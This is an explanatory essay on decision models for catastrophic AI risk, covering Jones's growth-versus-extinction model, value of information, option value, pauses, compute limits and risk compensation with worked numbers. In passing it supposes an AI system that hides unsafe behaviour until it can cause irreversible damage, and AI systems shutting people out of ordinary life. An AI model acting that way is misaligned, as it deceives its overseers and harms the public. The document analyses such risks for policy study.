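Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts from income instead of lifespan. In his first model, using AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but carries a yearly extinction risk of *δ* = 1%. Society can stop at any time and keep the income it has reached. Jones measures wellbeing by

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1 − *γ*)

where *c* is consumption and *ū* is a constant that makes life better than death. The curvature *γ* determines how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the second term becomes log *c*.

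Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

*δ* × *v*(*c*) < *g*

Here *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States it is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. If the yearly risk is 1%, a year of AI at first costs 1% × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and yields 10%. As people become richer, they value their lives more and extra consumption less, and society should stop using AI when *v* reaches 10. If the yearly risk is 2%, the cost starts at 12%, and society should not use AI at all.

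When *γ* is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before society stops. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33%. When *γ* is 2, society stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

Jones's second model has a single decision. AI either causes extinction immediately, or it raises growth permanently from 2% to 10% and may also halve the mortality rate. The highest acceptable risk is

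*δ** = 1 − (expected welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI)

| Curvature *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the middle column, infinite consumption hardly raises the acceptable risk when *γ* is 2 or 3, because wellbeing has an upper limit. With *γ* = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, *ū* must be 7 to match the American value of life. Wellbeing is then 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. If consumption stayed at today's level without AI, infinite consumption would justify a risk of one-seventh, or 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver some of the same gain without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

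Longer lives don't lose their value in this way, so halving mortality raises the acceptable risk much more than infinite wealth does. Someone with *γ* = 2 should reject an 11.76% risk, as in the pause example, if they expect AI only to make people richer, but should accept it if AI would also double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. In Jones's model with *γ* = 2 and infinite consumption, a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged. If AI halves mortality, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations also live longer and the population grows faster.

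That 91% applies to a choice between now and never. If people could wait ten years and get the same benefits more safely, someone who barely discounts the future would lose very little by waiting. Jones acknowledges that investment in safety might lower the risk and make a delay worthwhile. Houlden (2024) extended the model to cover pauses in a post on *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*. According to a correction added in August 2025, the code had found local optima instead of the best overall answers, and some of the optimal pauses were longer than zero. The original table could therefore have led readers to conclude wrongly that those pauses weren't worthwhile.

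Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he notes, many people think extinction is worse, and those people should accept less risk than the table shows.

### Can slower progress increase the total risk?

Jones assumes that society is safe once it stops using AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider what happens if existing technology is already dangerous. In their first model, the yearly hazard *δ* depends on the level of technology *A*. As in Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe depends on the total hazard, here called *X*:

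*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / (speed of progress at *A*) d*A*

Faster progress reduces *X* because people spend less time at each dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous stage lasts 100 years and carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. The chance of catastrophe during the stage is then 18%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 9.5%. If progress stopped within the stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain, however small the yearly hazard.

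This helps only if later technology is safer. In their second model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason it might be. New technology is more dangerous by itself, but a planner can give up some consumption to make it safer. As people become richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, but it falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if *γ* is greater than 1.

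In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, the risk of existential catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise this chance by about 0.7 percentage points. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer, so even someone who cares only about avoiding extinction should want it.

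The conclusion is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technology rather than from having it, as with the step hazard in Gan's model. Suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power *ζ*. Without any change in safety policy, the total hazard from a given amount of progress is proportional to the speed raised to the power *ζ* − 1. Doubling the speed has no effect on the total if *ζ* is 1, as Jones assumes, and doubles it if *ζ* is 2. Rushed AI development could well have a *ζ* above 1, because developers would have less time to learn from one system before building the next. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that a good policy response can make faster progress safer even for some values of *ζ* above 1, but they don't claim this holds generally.

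They also assume that the planner makes the best trade-off between safety and consumption. Commenters on an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected in 2019 that countries, however rich, may pursue dangerous technology because they fear being conquered. In that case, growth wouldn't necessarily make them more careful.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns a slowdown of all technology, whereas a pause in frontier AI would let vaccines, safety research and most other work continue. They say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies. It gives a reason to oppose permanent stagnation, but little reason to reject a temporary pause in one especially dangerous field.

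### A ceiling on risk

A decision-maker can also combine the two objectives by setting a **risk ceiling**, ruling out every option whose probability of catastrophe is above it, and choosing the remaining option with the highest expected value. The AI Futures Project's proposal to cap each company's risk is an example of such a ceiling.

In the pause example, an 11% ceiling on risk rules out continuing and leaves the pause, however much value it loses. A 12% ceiling permits both, so the pause is better only if it loses less than 0.99% of the value of a good future. A 10% ceiling rules out both, and the decision-maker has to find a safer option, such as a longer pause or never building AI. Once an option is below the ceiling, they can stop looking for further reductions, unlike someone who minimizes risk.

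A ceiling may appeal to people who disagree about the value of the distant future but agree that some risks are unacceptable. It also prevents a company from deciding that its own profits justify a large risk to everyone else. But whoever sets the ceiling still has to weigh risk against delay. If the risk starts at 11.76% and safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, a 5% ceiling requires a wait of about eight years. The last of those years lowers the risk from 5.6% to 5%, and at Bostrom's mortality rate, about one in forty of the people still alive would die during it. Someone who counts only present lives would think that last year of delay isn't worth it, while someone who accepts the premises of maxipok would want a much lower ceiling.

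The rule also has to specify what the ceiling covers. If the ceiling is 1% for each company, ten companies with independent risks could together create a 9.6% risk of catastrophe. Risk can accumulate in the same way under a ceiling for each year or each new model.

Bostrom thought that allowing AI development only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that regulators could struggle to define the standards precisely enough. They would also have to decide whose risk estimate to use. When forecasts differ as much as those for epidemics, one assessor could approve a project whose risk another would put far above the permitted limit. A cautious regulator could require even a pessimistic estimate to fall below the limit, which would give companies a reason to pay for tests that narrow the uncertainty.

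A ceiling that binds only some developers can increase the total risk. Suppose a careful developer could launch at 12% risk, and a rival beyond the regulator's reach would launch at 20% if the careful developer did not. A 10% ceiling stops the careful developer, so the world faces the 20% risk. To avoid this, the regulator would have to apply the ceiling to the probability of catastrophe from all developers under each policy, not to each project separately.

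## The value of information and of keeping options open

A regulator who sets a ceiling on risk gives companies a reason to pay for tests. The value of a test depends on how much its result would improve the choice. *The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard, who later gave influence diagrams their name, with working out the theory in 1966. The article gives the example of a day with a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit. Going out without an umbrella carries an expected loss of $50, so an umbrella is worth buying if it costs $20. With a perfect forecast, the suit's owner would buy one only if it was going to rain, which reduces the expected cost to $2. The forecast is therefore worth up to $18.

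The **value of perfect information** is the expected improvement from learning an uncertain fact exactly before choosing. For someone minimizing risk, it is

(lowest average risk from one fixed choice) − (average risk when the best choice follows each answer)

The value of information is never negative for a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it. It is zero if every possible answer leads to the same choice. Real studies give imperfect information because their results may be wrong, so the value of perfect information is an upper limit on what a study is worth.

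### A study of the rivals

In the pause example, the chance that a careful developer leads falls to 0.7 if there is a pause. Suppose that figure is the average of two equally likely cases. The chance is 0.9 if most rivals would obey the pause and 0.5 if many would cheat.

To represent this, a modeller adds a chance node for the rivals' behaviour, with an arrow to *L*, the node for a careful leader. With no other change, the pause still carries a 10.88% risk and continuing 11.76%. Now suppose the modeller also adds an information arrow from the new node to the decision. A pause that rivals obey carries a risk of 8.56%, so the decision-maker pauses. A pause that rivals ignore carries 13.20%, so the decision-maker continues and accepts 11.76%. The average is

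0.5 × 8.56% + 0.5 × 11.76% = 10.16%

Knowing about the rivals is therefore worth 0.72 percentage points, almost as much as the 0.88 points that the pause achieves by itself.

An intelligence report on the rivals could be wrong, so the diagram represents it as another chance node, with an arrow from the rivals' behaviour to the report and an information arrow from the report to the decision. Suppose the report is right 80% of the time, however the rivals behave. After a favourable report, the risk of pausing is 0.8 × 8.56% + 0.2 × 13.20% = 9.49%. After an unfavourable one, it is 12.27%, so the decision-maker continues.

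| Accuracy of the report | Best strategy | Expected risk | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Pause | 10.88% | |
| 60% | Pause whatever it says | 10.88% | 0 |
| 80% | Pause only if it is favourable | 10.62% | 0.26 |
| 90% | Pause only if it is favourable | 10.39% | 0.49 |
| 100% | Pause only if it is favourable | 10.16% | 0.72 |

If the report is less than about 69% accurate, pausing remains the safer choice even when the report is unfavourable, so the report has no value for the decision. An agency that improved its accuracy from 50% to 65% would have learned a good deal about the rivals, but its reports would still not change the choice.

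The gain also has to outweigh the expense of the study and any risk added while it is under way. If development continues for a year while analysts study the rivals, and that year adds more than 0.72 points of risk, even a perfect answer isn't worth the delay. Information can also do harm when there are several decision-makers. If the rivals can read the study, a finding that inspectors would miss most cheating might encourage them to cheat.

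### Putting a price on research

How much money is 0.72 percentage points worth? The answer seems to require a price for avoiding a catastrophe, and Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, found published values from $10 billion to infinity (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). Barrett, who had also worked on ASI-PATH, avoided the problem by comparing research with the other things a decision-maker could buy. Research is worth its cost as long as the whole package, research included, removes at least as much risk per dollar as the best option did before. The most that research can be worth is then

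*c*₁ × (risk removed with research / risk removed without it) − *c*₂

where *c*₁ is the cost of the best option without research and *c*₂ is the expected cost of the option chosen afterwards.

Suppose the pause costs $100 billion. It removes 0.88 points of risk compared with continuing. A decision-maker who knows how the rivals would behave pauses only half the time, at an expected cost of $50 billion, and removes 1.60 points on average. By the formula, the knowledge is worth up to 100 × 1.60 / 0.88 − 50 = $132 billion, more than the pause costs. This figure assumes the decision-maker is willing to pay for more risk reduction at the same rate, since Barrett sets budget limits aside.

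Barrett's own example is a fault tree for global catastrophe from asteroids, comets or nuclear war, and does not include AI. Its two decision nodes are a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids and a $1.8 trillion programme to store a year's supply of food for all of humanity. The food could help people survive any of the three disasters.

| | Model includes nuclear war | Model excludes it |
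|---|---|---|
| Most cost-effective option on average | Food | Asteroid programme |
| Probability that it really is the most cost-effective | 80% | 99.9% |
| Value of perfect information | $2 billion | $400 million |

Adding nuclear war to the model changes the recommendation and makes research five times as valuable. The inputs are rough, with the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war ranging from zero to 0.1%, and Barrett offers the results only as an illustration.

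Barrett also writes that research can have value even if the best option is expected to stay the same. This is true if there is a small chance that the research will change the choice, such as the 0.1% in the last column. If no result could change the choice, the expected cost and expected risk reduction are the same with or without research, and the formula gives a value of zero.

The shortage of estimates is again the obstacle for AI, because the calculation needs a range of plausible effects for every policy. Barrett suggests starting with a broad model and crude ranges, then using the value of information to decide which part to study more closely. In the pause example, that would mean studying how rivals would behave before refining the probability of disaster in each state.

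### Questions that change beliefs but not choices

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses "value of information" in a different sense, for how much people would learn from a near-term event about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. To find the most informative events, the researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asked each to name events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the risk.

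Each question's score is the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer would remove on average. The highest score was 6.3%, for a question about whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffective. The second-highest, 3.6%, was for a question about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight people answered, so one strong opinion could move a question far up the list, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

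These scores measure changes in belief, which can be far from the value of a better choice. In the pause example, suppose the risk in the worst state, with inadequate research and a careless leader, is either 0 or 80% instead of 40%. Learning that it is 0 would put the overall risk at 7.3% with a pause and 8.6% without one, and learning that it is 80% would put it at 14.5% and 15.0%. For someone who expects a pause, this answer would score about 2% on McCaslin and colleagues' measure, higher than all but two of the questions their superforecasters rated. But pausing is better in both cases, so the answer has no value for this decision.

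Conversely, a forecaster who is sure that development will continue has no reason to care how rivals would behave in a pause, because the risk of continuing is 11.76% whatever the rivals would do. That question would score zero, although its answer is worth 0.72 points to someone choosing whether to pause.

Conditional trees could still help with decisions if the organizers asked for estimates of the risk under each policy, both if the event happens and if it doesn't. Comparing two policies would then take twice as many estimates, and McCaslin and colleagues already describe the method as labour-intensive. The links in their trees need not be causal, since an event can be a good signal of risk without causing it. Non-causal links are a problem only if someone uses the tree to decide which events to prevent.

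A question's usefulness also depends on when it is answered. The top-scoring question concerns events up to 2050, so its answer can't guide a choice about a pause in the 2020s. By the time large numbers of people have died, a pause may no longer be possible.

### Irreversible steps

If answers will arrive later, a decision-maker can sometimes wait for them. Economists first studied this with wild land, which people can preserve now and develop later but can't restore after developing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper that year, introduced quasi-option value, called **option value** here. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying a decision to commit to an irreversible action.

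Suppose a developer can build a powerful AI system now, with a 90% chance that it is safe. An unsafe system causes a catastrophe, worth 0 as before, while a good future is worth 1. If the developer waits, tests will catch 80% of unsafe designs in time to fix them, but the delay costs 3% of the value of a good future. (How large that cost should be is a question of values, as with the pause.)

| Choice | Chance of success | Value |
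|---|---|---|
| Build now | 0.90 | 0.900 |
| Wait, then build without using the tests | 0.90 | 0.97 × 0.90 = 0.873 |
| Wait, test and fix | 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.98 | 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951 |

Waiting is better than building now by 0.051. The option value is larger, at 0.951 − 0.873 = 0.078, because its baseline is waiting without learning rather than building now. The difference of 0.027 is the loss from delay.

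Economists have confused these two quantities. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, traced a colleague's denial that option value is always positive to this confusion. Option value is positive whenever waiting brings useful information, but the net advantage of waiting can still be negative, in which case the developer should go ahead despite the irreversibility. Fisher and Hanemann also warned against adding option value as a separate benefit at the end, because an analysis that lets later choices depend on later information already includes it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value is also distinct from the value of information in the whole decision, though bounded by it. In the example, someone with no prospect of learning would build now, so the chance to learn is worth 0.051, not 0.078.

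The argument changes if a rival may build first. Suppose the rival's system has only a 70% chance of being safe, and a good future that arrives through the rival comes after the same delay, so it is worth 0.97 × 0.70 = 0.679. If *r* is the chance that the rival gets there during the wait, waiting is worth

(1 − *r*) × 0.951 + *r* × 0.679

which falls below 0.900 once *r* passes about 19%. A rival with a 10% chance of finishing in any given year would reach that limit in a little under two years.

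If *r* is 30%, the developer should build now, although the option value of waiting is still positive (0.054). The tests would be just as good, but the developer might never get to act on them. An agreement that also stopped the rival would reduce *r* to zero and make waiting worthwhile again, raising the value from 0.900 to 0.951 without improving anyone's safety techniques.

It isn't always obvious which step is irreversible. Nobody can recall a superintelligence, but a pause may also have permanent effects. Although a company can end a pause whenever it likes, a careful developer that loses its lead during one may not get it back. Bostrom's worry about permanent control over technology is that a pause might never end. A modeller should work out which later choices each option removes, including the option that sounds cautious.

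### Learning by waiting or learning by doing

All of this assumes that waiting produces the answer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make the same assumption in a model of an economy that can adopt a new technology, such as generative AI, one sector at a time. In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will lead to a disaster, which would take 20 years to appear on average. When it does, half of the sectors using the technology can't give it up, and they suffer damage of one to five times their output. If *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming and *λ* = 0.05 is its yearly rate of arrival, *μ* changes each year without one at the rate

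−*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

As *μ* falls, more sectors should adopt, starting with those that have the least to lose. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table applies the adoption rule to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is coming | Best share of sectors at 2.6% growth | Best share at 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
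| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. Adoption is slower at the higher rate partly because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little.

Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If it can't do that, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some rule of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone.

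The decades in the table depend on a simplifying assumption, acknowledged as such, that society learns equally fast however many sectors use the technology. Under it, twenty years without trouble are reassuring even if hardly anyone has adopted the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, considers the opposite case, in which regulators learn about harms only from real use. Faster adoption then reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger still if people can reverse it. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without market deployment.

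Fisher and Hanemann had faced the same objection over land. They distinguished dependent learning, which requires development, from independent learning, which doesn't, and thought that which one applies depends on the facts. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether the seabed holds oil, but a biologist can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting it down. They added that even when learning requires some development, a small amount may be enough.

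AI seems to involve both kinds. Researchers can test for some dangerous abilities before release, but they can't observe a labour market's response to a system that nobody uses. Suppose that in the building example only a limited trial reveals unsafe designs, and that an unsafe system has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe during the trial itself. If it doesn't, the developer catches and fixes it 80% of the time, as before. The trial is then worth

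0.97 × (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.8) = 0.943

compared with 0.900 for building now and 0.873 for waiting without a trial. The trial remains the best choice until the chance that an unsafe system causes a catastrophe during it reaches 65%. Gans's argument is therefore strong for harms that appear early and can be undone. It is much weaker for a system that would do nothing visibly wrong until it could do irreversible damage, because then the trial either teaches nothing or is itself the disaster.

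A pause can be a trial too. The rivals' behaviour may be hard to discover in advance and easy to see once a pause begins. Suppose the decision-maker pauses for a short time, extends the pause if rivals obey and resumes development if they cheat. If the false start costs nothing, the expected risk is 10.16%, as if the decision-maker had known from the beginning. More realistically, the careful developer loses some of its lead. If its chance of leading drops from 0.8 to 0.75 after a false start, and research gains nothing, the risk in that case is 12.4%. The expected risk is then

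0.5 × 8.56% + 0.5 × 12.4% = 10.48%

This plan is 0.40 points better than committing to the full pause. It requires a review date early enough to limit the losses and monitoring good enough to show whether rivals have stopped. To represent the plan, the diagram needs a second decision, with an information arrow leading to it from what the monitors observe.

### Research that informs and research that protects

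Interpretability research can lower risk in two ways. It can show a developer that a particular system is dangerous, which improves the choice of whether to launch it. It can also lead to better training methods, so that fewer systems are dangerous to begin with. An influence diagram needs a separate path for each. One goes from funding to the quality of the inspection report, and then by an information arrow to the launch decision. The other is an arrow from funding to the event "the system is unsafe".

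Suppose a developer has a finished system with a 10% chance of being unsafe. The developer can launch it or rebuild it by a slow method that is certain to be safe but loses 15% of the value. With no further information, launching is worth 0.90 and rebuilding 0.85, so the developer launches. Now suppose interpretability tools detect 80% of unsafe systems and raise no false alarms, while better training halves the chance that a system is unsafe.

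| What the research provides | Value | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | |
| Detection only | 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.85 = 0.968 | 0.068 |
| Better training only | 0.950 | 0.050 |
| Both | 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.85 = 0.984 | 0.084 |

A modeller who leaves out either route undervalues the research. One who estimates the two gains separately and adds them overvalues it, because 0.068 + 0.050 = 0.118, whereas the two together gain only 0.084. Better training prevents some of the flaws that the tools would otherwise have caught. (If the research also speeds up work on capabilities, that needs an arrow of its own.)

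Forecasting questions treat events as evidence about risk, but they don't capture how choices can affect whether those events happen. In the conditional-trees interviews, one expert proposed a warning sign for 2050 that included leading researchers considering the largest models impossible to interpret with the technology of the time. A forecaster would take that as evidence of how dangerous the situation is, but a funder can also make it less likely by paying for interpretability research.

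Detection helps only if someone acts on what the tools find. If competition leads the developer to launch regardless of the results, detection alone is worth nothing, and only the 0.050 gain from better training remains. A law against launching systems that fail inspection would restore the 0.068 gain from detection, but it would achieve nothing without tools that can tell safe systems from unsafe ones. A funder evaluating the tools without the law, and a legislature evaluating the law without the tools, could each conclude that their option is worthless, even though adopting both would raise the value from 0.900 to 0.968.

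## When the direction of a policy's effect is unknown

**Sign uncertainty** is uncertainty about whether a policy raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe, rather than about how much it lowers it. A pause could give the lead to reckless developers, a compute limit could push researchers towards methods that are harder to police, and better safety techniques could encourage companies to take more risk. By contrast, inspection tools that nobody acts on waste money but don't make a catastrophe more likely.

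Both doubts can arise in the pause example. If *l* is the probability that a careful developer leads after a pause, the risk of catastrophe is

19% − 11.6% × *l*

With *l* at 0.70, the risk under a pause is 10.88%, compared with 11.76% for continuing. Someone who thinks *l* could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75 expects a pause to reduce the risk by between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points, and is unsure only about the size of the benefit. But the benefit vanishes when *l* falls to about 0.62, its **switching value**, and below that a pause raises the risk, which reaches 12.04% at 0.60. So a pause reduces the risk if it lowers the careful developer's chance of leading from 80% to 70%, but raises the risk if it lowers that chance to 60%, and few people could claim to know which of these a real pause would do.

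### Pauses

Developers keep accumulating chips during a pause. In Gan's scenario, a developer that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual research share initially moves twice as fast as it otherwise would, and is still 35% faster at the end. Critics call the accumulated chips a **hardware overhang** and fear that a sudden catch-up would be more dangerous than steady progress.

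Gan acknowledges that his result on overhang depends on each step in capability being equally dangerous however fast developers take it. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms, that means an exponent *ζ* of 1, and a higher *ζ* makes rushed steps more dangerous. But a pause leaves developers with more safety knowledge at every later step. Putting the exponent into Gan's scenario, the extra knowledge outweighs the extra speed at each later step as long as

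*ζ* < 1 + (monthly growth of safety knowledge) / (monthly growth of research speed) = 1 + 0.086 / 0.058 ≈ 2.5

If safety research were half as productive, the limit would be about 1.7. If it achieved nothing and existing systems posed a constant danger, a pause could only add risk. Nobody has measured *ζ* or the productivity of safety research. A developer could also avoid the surge by restarting with a much smaller research share.

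Losing the lead is a more serious concern, but a halt may shrink the lead more slowly than rivals' current speed would imply, because a rival that learns by copying has less to copy once the leader stops. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's work, so it would need 12 months to close a six-month gap if the leader stopped.

| Policy in Gan's two-country scenario | Risk of catastrophe |
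|---|---|
| Both countries race | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% |

The table assumes that the first country to finish its project ends the danger from both, perhaps by using its AI defensively. If the follower finishes its project anyway, the risk under the 24-month mutual pause is 79%.

Some domestic rules backfire in this scenario. A monthly cap on risk, or a requirement to use only older models for AI research, lowers the probability that the leading country causes a catastrophe but raises the total probability of one worldwide. Both rules slow development late, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research instead spreads the delay over the whole period.

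Anthropic has reasoned from its rivals' behaviour in a similar way. In February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the pause example, the equivalent policy is to pause only if *l* would stay above 0.62. This rule is sensible for a company that really is the careful one, but most companies probably think they are. If the leading companies are only a few months apart, each can decide that its lead is too small and keep developing.

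A broad pause answers both objections if inspectors can verify it and its terms control how developers use their accumulated chips after it ends. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would halt training above a threshold. The proposal requires hardware that enforces the limit, a way to trace chips, and regulators with the power to act.

The broader the pause, the more it matters whether it would ever end. Biologists halted some recombinant-DNA experiments in 1974 and soon resumed them under safety rules, but Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 led to a permanent phase-out.

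### Compute limits

Developers can respond to a limit on hardware by looking for more efficient algorithms. In a hypothetical example of how this could help or harm, dangerous AI needs 1,000 times the effective computing power (hardware multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) of today's largest training runs. Hardware grows fourfold and efficiency threefold each year, so developers reach the dangerous level in 2.8 years.

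A permanent limit at today's hardware leads researchers to concentrate on efficiency, so efficiency grows fourfold a year. They reach the dangerous level after five years instead. But anyone with the hardware for one of today's largest training runs can then build dangerous AI, which would have taken almost 50 times as much hardware without the limit. The limit gives safety researchers more time, but it also allows more developers, some of them careless, to build dangerous AI. In the pause example, the limit would raise *S* and lower *L*.

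A temporary limit can even make the date earlier. If companies keep buying chips at the usual rate and the limit ends after 2.5 years, hardware and efficiency will each have grown 32-fold by then. Developers can immediately use 1,024 times today's effective computing power, about three months earlier than without the limit. If the limit discourages purchases, so that hardware only doubles each year while the limit lasts, the date is about five months later than without it.

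Researchers disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on computing power. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though caps at a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train frontier models in 2025 might slow it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead assumes that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to growth in computing power, so halving the growth in computing power would halve the growth in task length. This assumption can hold only if algorithmic progress slows too.

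If a limit barely affects algorithms, it achieves less than its supporters hope. In the example, a limit brings danger forward only if it makes researchers find efficiencies *faster*. If efficiency grows at its usual rate and companies still stockpile chips, the temporary limit would change nothing.

A limit may also raise the price of computing power, which developers need for safety work too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled rivals who divide their computing power between safety and performance. Three numbers describe the technology:

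- *α* is the percentage by which safety rises when a developer puts 1% more computing power into it.
- *β* is the same figure for performance.
- *θ* is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1%.

Safety here means the odds that a developer doesn't cause a disaster. When rivals are identical, a higher price makes disaster less likely only if *θβ* is greater than *α*. With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, a developer that halves its computing power for both purposes raises its safety by 41% if *θ* is 2, but lowers it by 16% if *θ* is 0.5. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an account of the same work, points out that the model can't show which values are realistic.

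Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing computing power for a developer only somewhat more careful than its rivals often made disaster more likely. Subsidizing a much more careful developer usually made it less likely. So did giving any one developer a subsidy so large that the others could no longer compete, because that developer could then concentrate on safety.

### Safety research

Safety research can speed up capability research, since a system that follows instructions reliably is also more useful. In the earlier example of a race between the two, doubling safety funding makes safety research 23% faster and raises its chance of finishing first from 44% to 50%. If the results also make capability research 10% faster, the chance rises only to 47%. The funding lowers the chance only if it speeds up capability research by more than 23%, which would be a very large spillover given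 how much companies already spend on capabilities.

Companies might also respond to safer technology by taking more risk, which economists call **risk compensation**. Robert Trager and four colleagues represented this in the safety-performance tradeoff model, and the research group Modeling Cooperation built an interactive version with Trager. In the model, each company chooses how capable to make its system. A more capable system is more likely to win the market but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts everyone.

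A simplified version shows what each company chooses. Two identical companies build systems with performance *p*₁ and *p*₂, which carry disaster risks *R*₁ and *R*₂. Winning is worth 1, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. The first company's expected payoff is

(1 − *R*₁)(1 − *R*₂) × *p*₁ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂)

When the companies are level, 1% more performance raises a company's chance of winning by half a percent of its current value. If risk rises by *k*% for each 1% of extra performance, the same step reduces the chance of avoiding disaster by *kR* / (1 − *R*) percent. Each company keeps improving performance until the two effects balance, at

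*R* = 1 / (1 + 2*k*)

If *k* is 2, each company accepts a 20% risk, and the chance that at least one causes a disaster is 36%. The table shows three safety techniques, each of which would halve the risk if the companies kept their original performance.

| What the technique does | Companies' response | Each company's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk at every level of performance | Performance rises by 41% | 20% | 36% |
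| Makes risk rise less steeply with performance (*k* = 1) | Performance more than triples | 33% | 56% |
| Halves the risk when companies can't raise performance further | None | 10% | 19% |

With the technique in the top row, the companies trade the whole safety gain for performance. The technique in the middle row leaves them less safe than before because it helps the most ambitious systems most, so companies give up less safety for each further gain in performance. The companies in the bottom row have reached what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where going further is prohibitively expensive, so they can't trade the safety gain for performance. Safety research may therefore help most where companies care least about safety, because those companies are already at the boundary.

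A rise in total risk is the least likely of these outcomes. Modeling Cooperation also found that it could happen, but only if the technique worked at all levels of performance and a particular formula determined who won, which the group thought highly unlikely in practice. Seat belts and bicycle helmets make people somewhat bolder, but not enough to cancel the protection. Similarly, in a version of the model in *Safety and performance with competing managers* where greater performance doesn't make a system more dangerous, cheaper safety leads rivals to spend more on performance, but they still end up safer.

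Total risk rises more easily when the choice is whether to use a technology at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states racing for a strategic advantage. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, use a safer but weaker version of the technology, or use the most powerful version it can build. A state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, 0 for victory and −*e* for defeat, where *e* measures the enmity between the two states.

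In the example with *e* at 0.3, the states always use the most powerful version if it carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between 17% and 20%, they can agree on more caution, and the state that is behind waits. Above 20%, the leader can wait too. A technique that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore end this restraint and raise the overall risk. Below 17%, any further improvement makes the world safer, because the states can't become bolder. Bitter enemies use the most powerful version even at higher risks, so safety techniques are more likely to help them than to backfire.

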